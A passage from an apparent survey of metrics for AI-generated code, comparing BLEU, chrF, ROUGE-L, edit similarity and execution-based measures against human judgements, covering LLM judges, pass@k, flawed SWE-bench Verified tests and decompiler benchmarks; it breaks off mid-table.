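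Whole-tree distance also works poorly for small edits to large functions. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) compares functions before and after security fixes, which usually change only a few lines. A normalised whole-tree measure gave an average similarity of just 0.27, so the paper compares only the altered parts of the trees. For such edits, token edit distance may be simpler. *When Models Edit Too Much* combines it with a separate count of the branches and nesting that a repair adds, to capture changes in structure without matching two trees.

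In decompilation, *Is This the Same Code?* (2024) uses tree edit distance to compare original programs with code recovered from WebAssembly, a compiled format that runs in web browsers. It uses the measure only for structure and assesses correctness separately. This use is more modest than RUBY's or CodeBLEU's, and the evidence supports it better. The measure would show that a decompiler had recovered a loop as a loop, which makes code easier to read, but would not be taken as proof that the program works.

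## How closely the text metrics agree with programmers' judgement

Three studies from 2022 compared text measures with the judgement of people who had read the generated code. The models they tested are now several generations old. None of the studies calculated word error rate, but they tested two related measures, ROUGE-L and character edit similarity, as well as chrF, which compares short runs of characters.

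### chrF

chrF ignores spaces and counts runs of one to six characters. For each length, it calculates the share of the candidate's runs that also occur in the reference, and the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the candidate. P and R are the averages of these two shares over the six lengths:

```text
chrF = 100 × 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R)
```

The formula gives more weight to R, so leaving something out costs more than adding something extra. Like BLEU, chrF gives credit for a matching run wherever it occurs. On the checkbox program, it ranks the three candidates in the same order as BLEU-4:

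| Candidate | BLEU-4 | chrF | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong method) | 78.3 | 80.6 | 86.3% |
| B (statements swapped) | 86.5 | 93.8 | 30.6% |
| C (correct, variable renamed) | 63.0 | 74.6 | 87.8% |

chrF differs from BLEU mainly in giving partial credit for a name that is nearly right. If a model called the nonexistent method `getHeights`, its output would score 94.6 on chrF but still 78.3 on BLEU-4.

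### Ratings of helpfulness

*Out of the BLEU* tested six measures on CoNaLa's short Python answers and the Hearthstone card classes. Sixteen software engineering researchers graded the CoNaLa snippets, with an average of about 4.5 grades per snippet, and four people graded every card. They used a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant that the snippet solved the problem, 3 that it needed a slight change, 2 that it needed significant changes but was still useful, 1 that writing the solution from scratch would be easier, and 0 that the snippet was irrelevant.

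Five models wrote the CoNaLa answers. The table shows their scores, with the grades converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Graders | BLEU | ROUGE-L | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa baseline | 8.7 | 12.4 | 36.5 | 17.5 |
| TranX | 26.7 | 28.6 | 49.2 | 28.3 |
| TranX with extra training data | 35.2 | 31.5 | 51.5 | 31.1 |
| The same, choosing the best of several answers | 40.1 | 33.1 | 52.8 | 32.7 |
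| Codex | 59.9 | 33.0 | 56.5 | 42.8 |

The graders thought Codex, OpenAI's code model from 2021, was much better than the others, but it scored level with the best version of TranX on BLEU. One likely reason is that TranX had trained on CoNaLa and could learn the style of its answers, whereas Codex was given only three examples. Codex scored highest on both ROUGE-L and chrF.

Five models give only ten pairs to compare, so the researchers created synthetic models by taking a real model's output and replacing 1% to 30% of the snippets. They replaced either the worst-graded snippets with the best available from other models, or the best-graded snippets with the worst available. This gave them more than 3,000 pairs of models for CoNaLa and more than 400 for the cards.

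For each pair of models, the researchers checked whether the difference in scores was larger than chance would explain. They redrew the test set 1,000 times, picking snippets at random and allowing repeats, and compared the two models each time. A difference counted as significant if it held with at least 95% confidence. They did the same with the human grades. A measure disagreed with the human grades if only one of them showed a significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions.

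The table's "all pairs" columns give the overall disagreement. The other two columns, calculated from the study's detailed results, cover only the pairs with a significant difference on that measure. METEOR is a translation measure that matches single words and penalises scattered matches.

| Measure | CoNaLa, all pairs | CoNaLa, difference found | Cards, all pairs | Cards, difference found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
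| BLEU | 17.95% | 8.0% | 45.1% | 22.2% |
| ROUGE-L | 10.69% | 4.7% | 20.9% | 2.3% |
| chrF | 8.49% | 4.5% | 28.3% | 9.6% |
| METEOR | 14.18% | 6.6% | 42.1% | 17.1% |
| RUBY | 19.21% | 8.2% | 33.6% | 3.7% |
| CodeBLEU | 16.53% | 5.5% | 62.5% | 6.3% |

chrF agreed best with the graders on CoNaLa, and ROUGE-L did on the cards. CodeBLEU's 62.5% looks terrible, but nearly all of it comes from missed differences. It couldn't separate 356 of the 435 pairs of card models, and when it did find a difference, it was usually right. BLEU had the more serious problem on the cards, where it was wrong about more than a fifth of the differences it found.

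These results also bear on Li and colleagues' claim that word error rate is more sensitive than BLEU-4. ROUGE-L, the metric in the study closest to word error rate, was more sensitive than BLEU on CoNaLa, where it showed no significant difference for 293 pairs, compared with 427 for BLEU. On the cards, the two were about equally sensitive, with 169 such pairs for ROUGE-L and 166 for BLEU. ROUGE-L was more often right on both datasets.

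The study has several weaknesses. Both datasets are in Python, and the card results come from only two real models and 66 test cards. The graders found no significant difference between those two models. The synthetic models share most of their snippets with one another, so thousands of pairs provide much less information than the same number of independent comparisons. The researchers also used the human grades to decide which snippets to replace when they built the synthetic models, and real improvements may not follow the same pattern.

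### How large a difference has to be

Papers often report improvements of one or two BLEU points. On CoNaLa, differences of less than two points were significant for only 192 of 590 pairs (33%). Differences of two to five points were significant for 732 of 774 pairs (95%), and all larger differences were significant.

Programmers may not notice even a significant difference in scores. Among pairs that BLEU separated by five to ten points, it disagreed with the graders 12.0% of the time, compared with 3.7% for ROUGE-L and 2.8% for chrF. BLEU was also the only measure that disagreed with them when the gap was more than ten points.

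*Out of the BLEU* recommends requiring a difference of at least five points on CoNaLa and two on the cards before calling one model better. These thresholds work for ROUGE-L and chrF but are too low for BLEU. On the cards, BLEU disagreed with the graders on 27.3% of the pairs whose BLEU scores differed by four points or more.

These thresholds don't transfer exactly to other datasets or metrics, because a larger test set can detect smaller differences and a point of ROUGE-L isn't equivalent to a point of BLEU. The thresholds are still a reason to be cautious about gaps of less than a point, like the smallest one in Li and colleagues' results.

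### Scores for single snippets

*Out of the BLEU* compared only whole test sets, because earlier research on translation suggested that reliable scores for single items need at least 15 grades each. Two groups have since used its grades for single snippets anyway. Both calculated Kendall's rank correlation, roughly the share of snippet pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

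On CoNaLa, Zhou and colleagues, who developed CodeBERTScore, found correlations of 0.374 for BLEU, 0.420 for ROUGE-L and 0.470 for chrF. In *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025), a different group, Zhou, Kim and colleagues, found 0.293 for BLEU, 0.441 for ROUGE-L and 0.474 for chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts single words and word pairs. The BLEU figures differ by 0.08 on the same grades, perhaps because the two groups split or smoothed the text differently, but the metrics rank in the same order in both studies. On the cards, METEOR had the highest correlation of the text measures, at 0.688, followed by chrF++ at 0.610, ROUGE-L at 0.583 and BLEU at 0.469.

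The graders often disagreed with each other too. Zhou, Kim and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between pairs of graders averaged only 0.257 on CoNaLa and 0.305 on the cards. Combining several grades removes some of this noise, but the rest limits how closely any metric can agree with the grades.

### Judgements of correctness

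In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Liguori, Improta and colleagues (2022) studied short assembly and Python snippets that two models, a recurrent network with attention and one that used CodeBERT, had written from English descriptions. The researchers read every test output and marked it correct if it did what the description asked, whether or not it resembled the reference. Several of them did this independently and then discussed their disagreements. They judged about half of the assembly snippets and 59% of the Python ones correct.

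The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with these judgements, with 1 being a perfect linear relationship. It shows both models' results where they differed.

| Measure | Assembly | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.81, 0.78 | 0.42, 0.54 |
| Character edit similarity | 0.72, 0.68 | 0.57 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.69, 0.66 | 0.50, 0.49 |
| BLEU-1 (single tokens only) | 0.72, 0.66 | 0.43, 0.48 |
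| BLEU-2 | 0.56 | 0.45, 0.47 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.50, 0.48 | 0.33, 0.44 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.13, 0.09 |
| Whether the snippet compiles | 0.35, 0.47 | 0.36, 0.38 |

Whether a snippet compiled was a better guide to its correctness than its BLEU-4 score. BLEU-4 did badly largely because the snippets were short. The assembly snippets averaged 4.75 tokens and the Python ones 11.90, so many had only one run of four tokens or none. BLEU-1 avoids this problem and did about as well as ROUGE-L, although it ignores token order. Order errors were probably rare in such short code.

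Pooling also seems to have affected the results. For assembly, BLEU-4 averaged 0.81 for correct snippets and 0.39 for incorrect ones. If those averages came from the same snippet scores as the correlations, the correlation would be at least 0.42, not 0.22 or 0.23. Liguori and colleagues probably pooled the n-gram counts to get the averages. If so, BLEU-4 distinguished large groups of correct and incorrect snippets fairly well, even though it was nearly useless for judging a single snippet.

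Exact match did best on assembly because the language offers few ways to write a given instruction. Of the correct assembly snippets, 79% were identical to their references. In Python, only 43% were, so exact match rejected more than half of the correct answers.

Edit similarity agreed best with programmers' judgement on Python, but it can give a high score to code that a small change has made wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a model had to write code that checked whether the remainder of a number divided by two was different from zero. Its answer differed from the reference by one character and checked whether the remainder was equal to zero, but its edit similarity was 0.94.

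These results come from two small models and a narrow kind of code. The researchers who tested the measures also judged the snippets, though judging correctness depends less on personal taste than judging helpfulness does. They left out CodeBLEU and RUBY because neither had a version for assembly.

### Usefulness and effort

Dibia and colleagues asked 49 professional programmers at a large technology company to rate solutions to problems from HumanEval, the Python benchmark with tests. Two CodeGen models and three versions of Codex had written the solutions. Each programmer rated 12 solutions, seeing each one alongside the problem, its tests and the reference solution. After excluding three participants for fast and inaccurate responses, the researchers had about two ratings for each of 290 solutions.

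The programmers first judged whether the two solutions were functionally equivalent, without knowing which was the model's. They then learned which was which, and rated how useful the model's code would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to fix. Each rating was on a five-point scale.

Usefulness had a correlation of 0.94 with low effort and 0.87 with accuracy. The same person answered all three questions in a row, which may have made the answers more consistent. Of the 213 solutions that failed the tests, the programmers still rated 90 (42%) at least somewhat useful. In one example, a function for counting even and odd digits failed on negative numbers, and a call to Python's absolute-value function would have fixed it. Of the 77 solutions that passed, they rated only two below "somewhat useful".

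Passing the tests correlated most strongly with perceived effort, at 0.62, compared with 0.48 for edit similarity and 0.36 for BLEU. Edit similarity came second even though edit distance should have an advantage in predicting effort, especially because the question asked about turning the model's code into a correct solution similar to the human one. One reason may be that a solution that passes needs no repair, however different it looks.

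The choice of problems probably made edit similarity look worse than it would on ordinary output. Dibia and colleagues took two thirds of their problems from cases where tests and edit similarity disagreed, because they wanted to study those cases. In an unselected sample from the largest model, the two disagreed only 30% of the time. The researchers also recorded how much work the programmers expected repairs to take, but not how long repairs actually took.

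The researchers then combined the two measures:

```text
combined score = 1                  if the code passes the tests
                 edit similarity    if it fails
```

This raised the correlation with usefulness to 0.70, from about 0.62 for tests alone. Suppose the checkbox program had a test that recorded which method it called. Candidate C, the correct program, would score 1. Candidate A would score 0.863 because it needs only one name changed, and candidate B would score 0.306.

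### Three different standards

The studies disagree less than it appears from their numbers, because they asked people different questions. Candidate A would be simply wrong by Liguori and colleagues' standard. In *Out of the BLEU* it would probably get a 3 for helpfulness, and Dibia and colleagues' programmers might rate it inaccurate but very useful. A text measure should give A a low score for correctness but a high one for ease of repair, so no single score can represent both.

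BLEU agreed less closely with programmers' judgement than the sequence-based alternative (ROUGE-L or edit similarity) in each study, although it did almost as well as token edit similarity in the Java-to-C# study. The gap depended on the length of the code and on whether the comparison used single snippets or whole test sets. Ren and colleagues had reported much higher correlations for BLEU, but from only three or four systems per task.

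### Newer models

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that few studies of newer models' code involve human reviewers. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) provide a useful comparison in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, although the 12 code models they tested date from 2023 and 2024. Two people rated 150 outputs for each task from 1 to 5, considering both correctness and readability.

| Measure | Translation between languages | Functions from descriptions |
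|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.281 | 0.558 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.286 | 0.576 |
| METEOR | 0.318 | 0.656 |
| chrF++ | 0.342 | 0.649 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.253 | 0.567 |
| Agreement between the two raters | 0.859 | 0.797 |

ROUGE-L's lead over BLEU almost disappeared, and BLEU was slightly ahead on both tasks when rank correlations were used instead of linear ones. The code was much longer than in the 2022 studies. Programs in the translation dataset average 491 tokens, so nearly every output has plenty of 4-grams. The smaller gap on longer code supports the view that short snippets caused much of BLEU-4's earlier failure. The researchers also split the code into subwords, which gave BLEU and ROUGE-L partial credit for names that were nearly right. chrF++ still did better than both, but with 150 outputs, differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance.

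All the text measures agreed much less with programmers' judgement on translation. Wang, Guo and colleagues explain that the models often stayed close to the original program, changing its statements only where the new language required it. The human reference did the same job but might do it quite differently. The description task depended mainly on calling a project's existing functions with the right arguments, and for that task the wording of the code is a fairly good guide to its quality. How tightly a task constrains the answer therefore seems to matter more than the choice of text measure.

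Some recent papers have chosen their measures based on the 2022 studies. *David vs. Goliath* uses chrF and edit similarity for driving scenarios because of *Out of the BLEU* and Dibia and colleagues' study, though neither tested that kind of code. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025) combines chrF with a language model's ratings and human labels because none of the measures was accurate enough alone. *Excision Score* (2025) compares text measures for code edits with test results instead of human ratings.

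### From characters and subsequences to word error rate

ROUGE-L gives the best indication of how closely word error rate would have agreed with programmers' judgement. When the only errors are wrong tokens in otherwise matching code, as in candidates A and C, ROUGE-L is exactly one minus the word error rate. These two values differ when tokens are missing, extra or out of place. Candidate B has a ROUGE-L of 57.1%, while one minus its word error rate is 42.9%. The difference is largest for output that never stops, since word error rate has no upper limit.

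ROUGE-L's results should apply well to word error rate for models that get the structure right and some names wrong. They suggest that word error rate would agree with programmers' judgement better than BLEU-4 on short snippets and about equally well on longer code. The results are a weaker guide for models that produce unnecessary code or put statements in the wrong order.

The findings on character edit similarity carry over less well to word error rate. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) groups token-level and character-level edit measures together, but they can rank the same outputs differently. In one example, Liguori and colleagues judged the output `for bytes in encoder:` correct, although the reference was `for byte in encoder:`. Its edit similarity is 0.95, but its word error rate is 20%, because one of the five tokens differs. The reversed check for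 a remainder, which is wrong, has an edit similarity of 0.94 and a word error rate of only 14.3% if the line is `if count % 2 != 0:`. Edit similarity therefore rates the correct line very slightly higher, while word error rate favours the wrong line by a wider margin.

*Lost in Transcription* (2026), a study of programming questions asked aloud, likewise criticises word error rate for treating a slightly misheard code term as a complete error. Partial credit for similar spellings probably helped edit similarity in the Python results, where its correlation was 0.07 to 0.08 higher than ROUGE-L's. On assembly, the gap was only 0.02 to 0.03. These gaps are an imperfect estimate of the benefit of comparing characters, because the two measures also use different formulas.

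chrF is the least relevant of the three. It looks at characters instead of tokens and largely ignores the order of long blocks, so it differs from word error rate in both respects. Its good results are evidence for giving partial credit to names, not for edit distance.

*Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, mentions reports that word error rate correlates weakly with human evaluation of ordinary text, but this may not hold for code, because prose allows far more rewording than most code does. A researcher could test this directly with little work by rescoring the snippets graded in *Out of the BLEU*, since the grades are public.

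### Language models as judges

A language model can also grade the generated code. Unlike a text measure, it can recognise that candidate C's new variable name is harmless, and it doesn't always need a reference.

Wang, Guo and colleagues had language models score the same outputs as the text measures. On code translation, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.791 with the human ratings, compared with 0.342 for chrF++. A method that graded outputs in batches and averaged five rounds reached 0.813, close to the correlation of 0.859 between the two human raters. On functions written from descriptions, GPT-4o reached only 0.570, about the same as ROUGE-L, and DeepSeek-V2.5 reached 0.685, slightly above METEOR. The researchers suggest that the models didn't understand the projects' own functions well enough. Small models were poor judges, and even the large ones often changed their choice between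 two outputs when the order was swapped.

Zhou, Kim and colleagues developed SWE-Judge, which prompts GPT-4o mini to grade code in several ways and averages the grades. Depending on the prompt, the model grades the code directly, reconsiders its first grade, checks whether the code is equivalent to the reference, writes tests and predicts whether the code would pass, or lists the properties that make the reference correct and looks for them in the code. The researchers use ten human-graded examples to choose the combination of prompts. SWE-Judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.603 with the CoNaLa grades, compared with 0.474 for chrF++. On the cards, its correlation was 0.704, slightly higher than METEOR's 0.688.

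SWE-Judge also agreed with individual graders about as well as they agreed with each other. Its average kappa was 0.241 on CoNaLa and 0.351 on the cards, compared with 0.257 and 0.305 between graders. But people agreed so little on these datasets that matching them is not a demanding test. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) therefore compares a judge with a human baseline and reports its agreement separately for items people agreed on and items they didn't.

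Newer language models can do well at rating helpfulness. *DevBench* (2026), a code completion benchmark, uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade completions for relevance and helpfulness. Three people also scored 450 completions, and the rank correlation between their average score and the model's grades was 0.81, ranging from 0.74 for C# to 0.87 for Python. But the model and the people disagreed strongly on 50 of the 450 completions (11%). Such errors may have little effect on an average over thousands of completions, but they matter to someone deciding whether to accept a particular one.

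Correctness is harder to judge. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight models to judge 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge but still made frequent mistakes. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier work that verdicts depend on the model, the task format and the wording of the prompt. Scores from papers that use different judges or prompts may therefore be no more comparable than BLEU scores computed with different tokenisers.

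Current models still make many such mistakes, mostly by rejecting good code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test in which 12 current models reviewed matching pairs of correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The researchers had run the modules in a simulator to confirm which ones worked. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. The strictest judge would reject more than half of a perfect model's output.

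## Execution accuracy and what tests miss

Execution accuracy is the share of candidates that give the right result when run, regardless of wording. Candidate C, the checkbox program with a renamed variable, gets full credit. Candidate B gets none because it doesn't compile. Candidate A passes unless a test checks which method the program calls.

### From query results to unit tests

A researcher can check a model's database query by running it and the reference query on the same database and comparing the rows they return. Most differences in wording don't affect the result, but a wrong query can return the right rows by accident. Suppose the question asks for dogs under 5 and the model writes a query for dogs under 10. If the dogs in the database are 2, 3 and 12 years old, both queries return the same two rows and the wrong one passes. Adding a seven-year-old dog would expose the error.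 To catch such errors, Zhong and colleagues ran queries on many artificial databases. A reasonable query can also fail, for example by returning each dog's age as well as its name when the reference returns only the name.

The usual check for programs is a set of unit tests, which call a function with chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected values. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced the HumanEval benchmark in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test OpenAI's Codex this way. They wrote its 164 problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, which already contains solutions to many existing problems. They argued that developers also judge code by tests, since a project usually accepts new code only if it passes them. Because running unknown code is a security risk, they ran the model's programs in a sandbox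 isolated from the host computer and the network.

### Passing within k attempts

A model can write several programs for the same problem, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. The obvious way to estimate it is to generate k programs per problem and count the problems solved, but the result varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number of programs, n, and count the number that pass, c. They then calculate the chance that a random choice of k programs includes at least one that passes, and average this over all problems:

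```text
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) = the number of ways to choose b items from a
```

The fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs fail. If 3 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. There are 252 ways to choose five programs from the 10, and 21 ways to choose all five from the seven failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

The estimate 1 − (1 − 0.30)^5 = 0.832, which treats the attempts as independent, is biased, as Chen and colleagues show. It tends to be too low because the same failed program can count more than once. They used 200 programs per problem and values of k up to 100. *VerilogEval* (2023), a benchmark for hardware code, also found that n has to be large for the estimate to be stable.

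A high pass@k is useful only if someone can pick out the program that works. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it wrote at least one working program for 77.5% of them. Submitting only the program with the highest average probability per token, out of the 100, solved 44.5%.

The score also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. For one version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, where variety helps. HumanEval is also small. If we treat its problems as a random sample of similar ones, the score of a model that solves half of them with one attempt each has a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points in either direction.

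### BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs

Chen and colleagues calculated BLEU for all the HumanEval programs generated by their largest Codex model. For each problem, they compared the scores of programs that passed the tests with those of programs that failed. The two sets of scores overlapped considerably, and programs that behaved differently from the reference often scored higher than programs that behaved the same. Chen and colleagues concluded that a better BLEU score may not mean more working programs. *VerilogEval* shows a similar overlap for two hardware problems.

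Atharva Naik tested this relation on a larger scale in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*. Each of ten models wrote one solution per problem for 164 HumanEval problems and 257 of MBPP's short problems. The first column of figures below gives Naik's correlations between a program's score and whether it passed its tests. The other two columns give correlations between each model's average score and its pass rate, calculated from the averages in the paper.

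| Measure | Single programs | Model averages, HumanEval | Model averages, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit similarity | 0.186 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.162 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| BLEU | – | 0.96 | 0.87 |

For single programs, the scores correlate so weakly with test results that they are almost useless. Edit similarity, the closest of the three to word error rate, accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in test results. BERTScore, a general-purpose measure for prose that also compares a language model's representations of words, had an even weaker correlation of 0.103.

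Averages over whole benchmarks follow the pass rate far more closely than scores for single programs do. Two of the ten models solved less than 3% of the problems, which makes a high correlation easier for any measure to reach, but without them BLEU's correlations with the pass rate are still 0.96 and 0.79. A single program's score depends heavily on the problem and on how conventional the solution is, but averaging over hundreds of problems removes much of this noise. BLEU can therefore indicate fairly well which of two very different models is better, even though it is a very poor guide to whether a program works.

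BLEU is a less reliable guide to execution accuracy when models are close in performance or differ in style. On MBPP, CodeQwen1.5 had the highest BLEU score of the ten models, 0.317, and solved 61.9% of the problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.246 but solved 78.6%.

Exact match was the least useful measure on these tasks. GPT-4 solved 80.2% of the MBPP problems, but only 0.4% of its programs, or one in 257, matched the reference. No two of the ten models differed significantly on exact match.

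### Tests that accept wrong code

Passing tests shows only that a program is correct for the inputs tested. For example, a function meant to find the largest number in a list might start from zero and keep any larger number. It wrongly returns zero when every number in the list is negative, but the tests will miss this error if every list they use contains a positive number.

HumanEval has fewer than eight tests per problem on average. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added 80 times as many and corrected some faulty reference solutions. Nearly all the models' scores fell, by up to 19.3% for pass@1 and up to 28.9% for pass@100. A larger drop for pass@100 is to be expected, because a problem counts as solved if even one wrong program among the 100 attempts passes the tests.

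### Tests that reject correct code

The opposite error has received less attention, but it helped end the use of SWE-bench Verified, a major benchmark of 500 problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the project's code, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and others check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

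OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they found. The reviewers judged that 59.4% of these problems had serious faults in the tests or the description.

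In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow, requiring details that a correct fix might not share. In one, the original fix added a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, but the tests import it, so a fix that used another name would fail before any test of its behaviour could run. Such tests have the main fault of exact match, because they can reject a correct program over its choice of function name.

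In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description didn't request. For example, one original fix corrected three faults in a mathematical function. The tests check all three, but the benchmark describes only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed on the others. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which were ones that a strong model often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark may have caused many of the remaining failures.

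Models that have already seen the answer also have an advantage on narrow tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce some original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified now carries the label "Flawed".

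Code that passes fair tests may still be unfit to merge into a project. It might duplicate an existing function, ignore the project's conventions or be too hard to maintain. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, therefore grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them.

### Code that fails and code that can't run

Execution accuracy counts a nearly correct program as a failure, although Dibia and colleagues found that programmers considered many failed solutions useful. One alternative is to report the share of tests passed. Chen and colleagues recount that the paper that introduced the APPS benchmark reported this share because so few programs passed every test that the strict results were unstable. But the share of tests passed isn't a good measure of how close a program is to being correct. If the right answer is "no"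 in half the tests, a program that always returns "no" passes half of them.

Pass-or-fail scores are also hard to use during training. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on a system that generates code in several languages, uses pass@1 as its main measure. It uses CodeBLEU only as a smoother signal of whether training is stable, not to choose between models.

Much code can't run on its own because it depends on other parts of its project. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SK2Decompile*, considered using unit tests to train their decompiler but found that writing them and recreating the right environment for real programs was often too complex and resource-intensive, so they instead rewarded the model for code that compiled. They could run the recovered code for only two of their four test sets, HumanEval and MBPP, which consist of short standalone problems. The other two sets came from real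 projects.

### How decompiler papers score their output

Decompilation is well suited to evaluation by execution, because running the original program gives the correct output for any input. *Self-Constructed Context Decompilation with Fined-grained Alignment Enhancement* (2024) defines the two usual measures. Re-compilability is the share of candidates that compile without errors, and re-executability is the share that also pass a set of tests. The paper gives more weight to re-executability as a better reflection of a decompiler's overall ability.

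The benchmark comes from *LLM4Decompile* by Tan, Luo and colleagues (2024), who translated the HumanEval solutions and tests into C. They compiled each solution at four optimisation levels, from O0 (none) to O3 (aggressive), and had models recover the source code. Higher levels change the program's structure more and make the task harder. Their "End" models work directly from the machine code, while their "Ref" models rewrite the output of Ghidra, a free rule-based decompiler. The table shows results averaged over the four levels for models with 6.7 billion or 22 billion parameters.

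| System | Re-executability | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 20.12% | 6.20% |
| Ghidra, rewritten by GPT-4o | 35.22% | 5.72% |
| LLM4Decompile-End, 6.7 billion | 45.37% | 13.53% |
| LLM4Decompile-Ref, 6.7 billion | 52.74% | 13.82% |
| LLM4Decompile-Ref, 22 billion | 64.18% | 13.85% |

GPT-4o made Ghidra's output much more likely to work but slightly less similar to the original source. Among the Ref models, the larger one had a test pass rate 11 points higher, while edit similarity barely changed. Edit similarity distinguished Ghidra from the specialised models but barely reflected later progress.

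The similarity scores are also hard to interpret. Tan, Luo and colleagues note that a score of 15% sounds poor even when the recovered function closely matches the original. They therefore asked GPT-4o to rate readability from 1 to 5. LLM4Decompile-End averaged 3.54, Ghidra 2.57 and GPT-4o's own decompiled code 2.44.

A year later, Tan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Decompile-Bench*, collected two million pairs of compiled and source functions from real projects. Their main measures are re-executability, edit similarity and the Relative Readability Index (R2I), which combines features of the code's syntax tree into a score. They report CodeBLEU in an appendix. These are the average results on HumanEval, where IDA is a commercial rule-based decompiler and "DCBench" is LLM4Decompile-End after further training on a tenth of the new data:

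| System | Re-executability | R2I | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.42% | 61.71 | 36.08% |
| Ghidra | 13.57% | 37.89 | 18.50% |
| IDA | 18.22% | 43.74 | 21.15% |
| LLM4Decompile-End | 16.22% | 74.35 | 38.34% |
| LLM4Decompile-DCBench | 20.89% | 77.46 | 46.22% |

The newly trained model scored best on all three measures, but the ranking of the others depended on the measure. IDA's code worked more often than LLM4Decompile-End's, although its edit similarity was only a little over half as high. GPT-4.1-mini's code worked least often, but it looked far more like the original source than the output of either rule-based tool.

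The same paper shows that training can move the measures in opposite directions. When the researchers trained LLM4Decompile-End on an unfiltered version of their data, its edit similarity on MBPP rose from 40.41% to 42.08%, but its re-executability fell from 20.54% to 18.17%. Edit similarity alone would have suggested that the unfiltered data helped. The researchers attribute the difference to the model producing plausible but incorrect code.

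Tan, Li and colleagues found a similar split between execution and readability. On HumanEval, GPT-5-mini's decompiled code passed the tests 56.75% of the time, compared with 41.71% for LLM4Decompile. An AI judge also rated its choice of names higher, at 4.23 out of 5 against 3.42. But it scored much lower on R2I, a measure of code structure, at 42.33 against 68.71.

### The same measure in different papers

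Scores with the same name are often not comparable across these papers. Ghidra's edit similarity on HumanEval functions was 6.20% in the 2024 paper and 18.50% in the 2025 one. R2I is a relative measure, so a decompiler's score depends on which others it is compared with. LLM4Decompile-End had an R2I of 74.35 on HumanEval when compared with the systems in the table above, but 54.57 when compared with models trained on different data.

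Execution results vary even more. Ghidra's pass rate on HumanEval functions was 20.12% in 2024 and 13.57% in 2025, but *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) reports 81%. Part of the gap may come from how each set-up compiles Ghidra's output. When Ghidra can't determine a type, it writes a placeholder such as `undefined4`, which isn't valid C, and supplying a definition for it can turn a failure into a pass. Translation researchers adopted SacreBLEU to address similar problems with BLEU, and execution accuracy seems to need an equivalent, because pass rates also depend on how researchers prepare the code.

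### Readable code that behaves differently

*CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (Liu, Huang et al., 2026) gives an example of why one score isn't enough. A function receives five whole numbers and returns the position of the first one that isn't greater than zero. The decompiler Angr recovered it as a tidy chain of conditions but gave the inputs an unsigned type, which can't hold negative numbers, so its version would read −1 as a very large positive number and return the wrong position. Ghidra's version is awkward because one of its return statements adds 4 to the result of a comparison, but it behaves correctly.

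An ordinary unit test might miss Angr's error or fail for an unrelated reason. C can silently convert a test's inputs to whatever type the recovered function declares, and if the number of inputs is wrong, the test may not compile. Tests of returned values also miss functions that only print something or change stored data. Liu, Huang and colleagues therefore run the original and recovered programs in the same way and compare what they print and the values that pass in and out of their functions.

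They compiled 240 small functions into 640 programs and tested five rule-based decompilers. Because the output of such tools often doesn't compile, a language model had up to 50 rounds to repair it. With the model GLM-4.7 doing the repairs, the results for the two best decompilers were:

| Decompiler | Programs that compiled | Printed output fully correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
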